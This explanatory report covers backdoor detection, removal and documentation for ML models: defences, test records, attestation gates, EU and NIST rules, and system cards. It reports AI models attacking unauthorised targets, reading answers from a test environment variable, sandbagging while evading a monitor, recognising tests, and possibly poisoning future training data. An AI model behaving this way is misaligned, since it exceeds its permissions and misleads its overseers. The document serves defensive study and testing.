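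Testers cannot check whether an unknown trigger meets the detection condition, because they do not know its size or robustness. They can still use the condition to interpret a clean result, which rules out single-trigger, single-target backdoors that meet it. The guarantee does not cover backdoors with several triggers or target labels, and the detector cannot find WaNet, an attack that slightly warps each image.

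#### Why the guarantee does not contradict the proofs

*CBD* needs only black-box access to the candidate, yet Goldwasser and colleagues proved that black-box tests cannot find their signature backdoor. The two results are compatible because noise would damage the signature, so the trigger has almost no robustness and falls outside *CBD*'s guarantee. An attacker can protect the signature with error-correcting codes, but must then change the input by much more than the noise does, so the trigger would normally exceed the guarantee's limit on trigger size.

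### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defence can make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one such method, which adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the trigger, adding the trigger to an input barely changes the averaged answer.

Xiang and colleagues tried a version of this against WaNet, using 1,024 noisy copies of each image and a majority vote. Even slight noise quickly reduced the attack success rate with little loss of clean accuracy, so noise can disable some fragile triggers that *CBD* misses. A large trigger that also resists noise, such as a bright sticker, may escape both methods. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger, and raising the noise in response eventually ruins the model's accuracy.

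Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that a defender can sometimes reduce or remove even an undetectable backdoor with only black-box access. Their methods draw on random self-reducibility, which means that the answer for one input follows from the answers for random inputs. A linear function f shows the idea:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To avoid giving the model an input x that may contain a trigger, the defender chooses a random r, asks the model about x + r and r, and combines the two answers. In a suitable number system, each of these inputs is random by itself, so the attacker cannot make either one contain the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time for any x, and the defender can reduce this error rate by repeating with new values of r.

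This method works only if the true answers have a suitable mathematical structure, whatever the attacker did to the model. No comparable formula gives the correct label of a photograph from the labels of random images, so the method is not yet a general repair for image classifiers or chatbots.

*ReQOR* (2026) uses the full-precision model as a guide to counter backdoors that quantisation activates. The defender runs harmless prompts through the full-precision and quantised versions and repairs the internal changes that quantisation caused. The defender does not need to know whether the model has a backdoor or what its payload is, but the method assumes that the full-precision model behaves safely. If a backdoor is already active at full precision, it is part of the behaviour that the repair is meant to preserve.

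## Recording the tests as evidence

A backdoor can work with one numerical precision, input length or system prompt and fail with another, so a test result means little without a record of the test conditions. A good record lets an outside reviewer rerun the tests and check whether the results justify the release decision.

### What a reviewer needs

To check a decision, the reviewer needs the raw scores as well as the verdicts, because a verdict of "not flagged" doesn't show how narrowly the candidate model passed. The reviewer also needs proof that the team set its thresholds before it saw the scores. Before testing, the team can write the thresholds into a test plan and post the plan's cryptographic hash in a dated log that nobody can edit. If someone changes a threshold later, the plan will no longer match the posted hash.

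To repeat the tests, the reviewer also needs:

- the digest of every file that affects the output, including the tokenizer, any adapter and each part of a split weight file
- the numerical precision, the inference software and the type of processor
- the full system prompt, chat template and sampling settings
- the version and settings of each detector, and the digest of any reference model
- the test inputs, the method of selecting them and the random seeds

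Test records need the full prompt, not just a summary, because small changes in wording can have large effects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity tasks in which the UK AI Security Institute checked whether the Astra model attacked targets outside its assignment. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

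The record should also include a copy of the test environment, because the environment can reveal answers. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, models had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target without knowing how many there were. Some interim versions of the model inferred the number from an environment variable whose name contained "single_true".

Even with the same seeds, a different processor can round numbers differently and change the generated text. The reviewer should therefore compare rates instead of expecting identical outputs. If 4.0% of 1,000 prompts produced harmful outputs in the original test and 5.1% did in the repeat, the difference is about 1.2 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it.

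To help the reviewer interpret the results, the record also lists the threats that the team tested and those it left out, the recall on positive controls, any exceptions, who approved the release and which events require a retest. A published version may need to omit the list of candidate triggers, because an attacker could use it to choose a trigger that the team does not test.

### An example record

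The model, the company and all the results in this example are invented. Larkspur drafts replies to customers, and an employee approves each reply before it goes out. The example shortens the digests, but a real record would give all 64 characters of each.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | Larkspur-8B-support 2.3, a downloaded base model with a merged LoRA adapter |
| Permitted use | Drafting replies for an employee to approve; no tools |
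| Files | Weights 9f3c…a71e; tokenizer 04bd…77c2 |
| Setup | 8-bit weights; inference software 5.1 on processor type A; system prompt 14 (c81a…3d90); chat template 3 (a94e…06b7); temperature 0.7 |
| Reference model | Official chat version of the same base model (52e0…b81f) |
| Inputs | 2,000 customer questions chosen at random from June 2026 (31ac…e5d8); seeds 1 to 5 |
| Threats tested | Short fixed phrases, 200 topics, payloads with fixed wording, bias by customer name |
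| Threats not tested | Input length, combinations of conditions, conversations of several turns |
| Test plan | Posted on 21 September 2026 (7d19…4c02); first candidate score on 24 September |
| Raw data | All prompts, outputs, scores and detector settings (e6f2…910b) |
| Exception | Payload search flagged the company's standard greeting; accepted under rule 6 of the test plan |
| Decision | Promote for the permitted use, 2 October 2026 |
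| Approver | Head of customer systems, who took no part in the tests |
| Retest | After any change to the files, setup or use; after a relevant new attack or a detector fault; otherwise by 2 April 2027 |
| Conclusion | No backdoor detected by the tests below, with the files and setup above |

The team also ran each test on positive controls and on ten clean controls.

| Test | Limit set in advance | Positive controls found | Clean controls flagged | Candidate's result |
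|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen triggers, list 9 (1,200 phrases and topics) | No effect above 5 points in a rerun | 19 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 61 flags at first; largest effect in the rerun 1.8 points |
| Payload search, BAIT | No Q-score above 0.9 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.93 |
| Memorised-text scan, version 0.4 | No similarity change above 0.5 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
| Paired customer names, 2,000 tasks per arm | 95% interval within 1.5 points of zero | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.3 points (−0.6 to 1.2) |

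The payload search needs the most explanation. Larkspur opens every reply with the same greeting, which can score as highly in BAIT as a planted payload. All ten clean controls had learned the greeting too, so BAIT flagged them. Under Rule 6, the team could accept harmless text that clean controls also produce, and no other text in Larkspur's results scored above 0.41.

The greeting could also have inflated the measured recall, because BAIT would have flagged every positive control for the greeting alone. The team therefore counted a control as found only if the search recovered the planted sentence.

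A reviewer can use this record to challenge the decision. For example, they might ask for a test of length triggers because some customers write very long messages. If the record listed only the tests the team ran, the reviewer could easily miss this gap.

### "No backdoor detected" and "no backdoor"

The conclusion in Larkspur's record describes the results of particular tests, and a reviewer can confirm it by repeating them. It does not establish that Larkspur has no backdoor, because that is a claim about every possible input. The conclusion could still be true if an attacker had planted a trigger that the tests missed, such as one that required two topics together.

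A clean result does not rule out even the threats that the team tested for. The memorised-text scan missed two of the ten planted backdoors, so it could also miss a real one of the same kind.

The record should include a detector's limits as well as its result, which an entry reading only "Microsoft scanner: clean" would omit. Microsoft says its scanner for language models works best on payloads with fixed wording and may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, which lets a model's owner recognise copies of the model. The company has not tested the scanner on models that also handle images or sound, and it recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

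OpenAI makes a similar distinction about Astra. In one test, the model had to solve very hard hacking problems while an easier but unauthorised target was within reach. Astra never attacked that target, but OpenAI warns that this does not show it would respect every limit in real use. The test covered only two planted services and one unusual kind of task.

Short summaries such as "passed security testing" tend to omit these conditions. To reduce this risk, a team can write one approved sentence for use outside the record, such as "Four tests found no backdoor in version 2.3 at 8-bit precision", and link it to the full entry.

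### Attaching the record to the model

A record kept separately from the model can end up describing the wrong file. Someone could replace the weights after the tests, or attach a clean model's record to a different model. An attestation prevents this because it is a signed statement that identifies the file by its digest.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a promotion gate based on attestations. The supplier makes two groups of claims:

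| Training claims | Release claims |
|---|---|
| Datasets, their versions and how the supplier sampled them | Name, version and digest |
| Training code and configuration | File format |
| Software environment | Whether the files include custom code |
| Training settings and random seeds | Results of malware and package scans |
| Processors and drivers | Summary of basic tests |
| Start and end times, log checksum and output digests | Permissions the model needs, such as network access |

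The supplier writes the training claims in the in-toto attestation format and signs them with Sigstore, a software-signing system. The release claims go into a CycloneDX 1.6 bill of materials, a list of the product's components.

Software can read the list. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, for example, a company can search its bills of materials for every model that used it, provided the bills include training data.

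#### Allow, quarantine or block

The gate first checks the claims and the file format. It can reject formats such as pickle, which can run hidden code when someone loads the file. It then verifies any signatures and scans the packages and files for malicious code. For high-risk models, it can also use evidence from a sandbox.

The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the model and produces a machine-readable record of each decision. Models that pass still run with limited permissions and restricted network access.

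Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads a model and tokenizer from a public hub. The files are unsigned, and their format can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines them and records the missing claims, the scan results and possible fixes, such as converting the files to a safe format or supplying a signature. If the team then loads the model in a sandbox and it tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block the model.

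#### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that the file has not changed since, but not how the model behaves. A supplier can sign its claims honestly without knowing that it trained the model on poisoned data, or it can knowingly sign false claims. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor and that static analysis cannot fully detect one.

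Their position paper has no empirical results. They plan to test the gate on compromised software packages, malicious files from model hubs and backdoored checkpoints. They define coverage as the share of steps in an attack that trigger at least one of the gate's rules.

This measure could overstate how well the gate finds backdoors. If the gate quarantined a backdoored model only because it was unsigned, the result would count towards coverage. But the gate would also quarantine a clean unsigned model, and it might allow the backdoored model once somebody had signed it. The planned test on harmless files would reveal the unnecessary quarantine but not the missed backdoor. Testing signed and unsigned copies of the same backdoored model would reveal both problems.

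A team can still use signatures in backdoor testing by signing its test record as an attestation about the candidate's digest. The gate can then block any model without that attestation. The record needs more detail than the proposal's release claims, which cover only minimal checks such as sanity and regression tests.

The proposal also stores some training claims, including random seeds, only as hashes. A reviewer can use a hash to check a value the supplier reveals later, but needs the value itself to repeat the training.

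### Binding duties in EU law

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to two kinds of attack that can plant a backdoor:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates pretrained components used in training

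Providers have to choose suitable measures and be able to justify them, because the article does not specify a detector, an acceptable error rate or a list of triggers.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the second to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A drafting assistant like Larkspur would probably not be high-risk, but a version that ranked job applicants would be.

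From the same dates, Article 11 requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include:

- any pretrained systems from third parties, and how the provider used or changed them
- the origin and selection of the training data
- the testing procedures, test data and metrics
- test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
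- the cybersecurity measures

A record like Larkspur's could supply much of the testing evidence. Under Article 18, providers must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so they need to store the raw data in a format that will stay readable that long. Article 10 also requires them to examine their datasets for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination.

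The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 53 requires them to document how they trained and tested a model. Article 55 also requires adversarial testing and cybersecurity protection for the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk. Neither article specifically requires developers to search for backdoors.

### Voluntary guidance from NIST

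NIST's guidance is more specific about attacks, but following it is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025) sets out a common vocabulary for attacks on AI, including backdoor poisoning and supply-chain attacks. It also covers defences and their limits, including cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers, and inspecting or repairing the finished model. A team can use its categories to fill in the lists of threats tested and not tested, but the categories do not provide a pass mark.

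The *AI Risk Management Framework* (NIST, 2023) is more useful for designing the record. It recommends that organisations document their test sets, metrics and tools, evaluate security and resilience, and state how far their results apply beyond the test conditions. It also calls for an explicit decision on whether to deploy. Its 2024 companion document for generative AI lists data poisoning among the security risks.

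A company can follow all this guidance without meeting its duties under the AI Act, but its records would contain much of the evidence it needs to show how it chose its measures.

### What developers disclose

Large developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. The cards can help a buyer decide what to test, but they leave out much of what a full test record contains.

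OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, does not mention a test for backdoors or poisoned training data. The system card's chapters on robustness, alignment and monitoring do not describe one either. OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing them. The card's safeguards section publicly summarizes an internal report containing details that could help attackers.

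OpenAI does disclose measures that would make some backdoors harder to plant. It encrypts Astra's checkpoints, restricts access to them and isolates the systems that train and run the model. These measures help protect the weights from tampering but would not stop poisoned text from entering the pretraining data.

#### Tests of hidden behaviour

The card's tests of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, come closer to backdoor testing. Researchers told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. They then checked whether a monitor could detect the sandbagging from the model's written reasoning. When they also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's cases and nearly all of those from the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

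This test works like a positive control, but the hidden behaviour came from an instruction in the prompt, so the result does not show how well OpenAI could find a backdoor in the weights.

The card also includes a test by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deception in AI models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo does not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. Backdoor tests have the same problem, since a trigger could be any sign that the model is in real use.

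Apollo tested a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. Readers can tell roughly what Apollo tested from that description, but a digest would let them check whether OpenAI released that version.

The card's change log is a good model for a test record. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores after finding a configuration error and noted the reason beside the new figures. A test record should also keep the old values so a reviewer can check whether the correction would have changed the decision.

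#### Anthropic's report on sabotage

Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 lists ways the model could cause harm, including by poisoning the training data of future models. NDTV quotes the company as expecting backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

If a developer has not reported a backdoor, buyers should not assume that it tested for one and found none. They can ask which kinds of trigger it tested, on which version of the model, and how many planted backdoors the same tests found.
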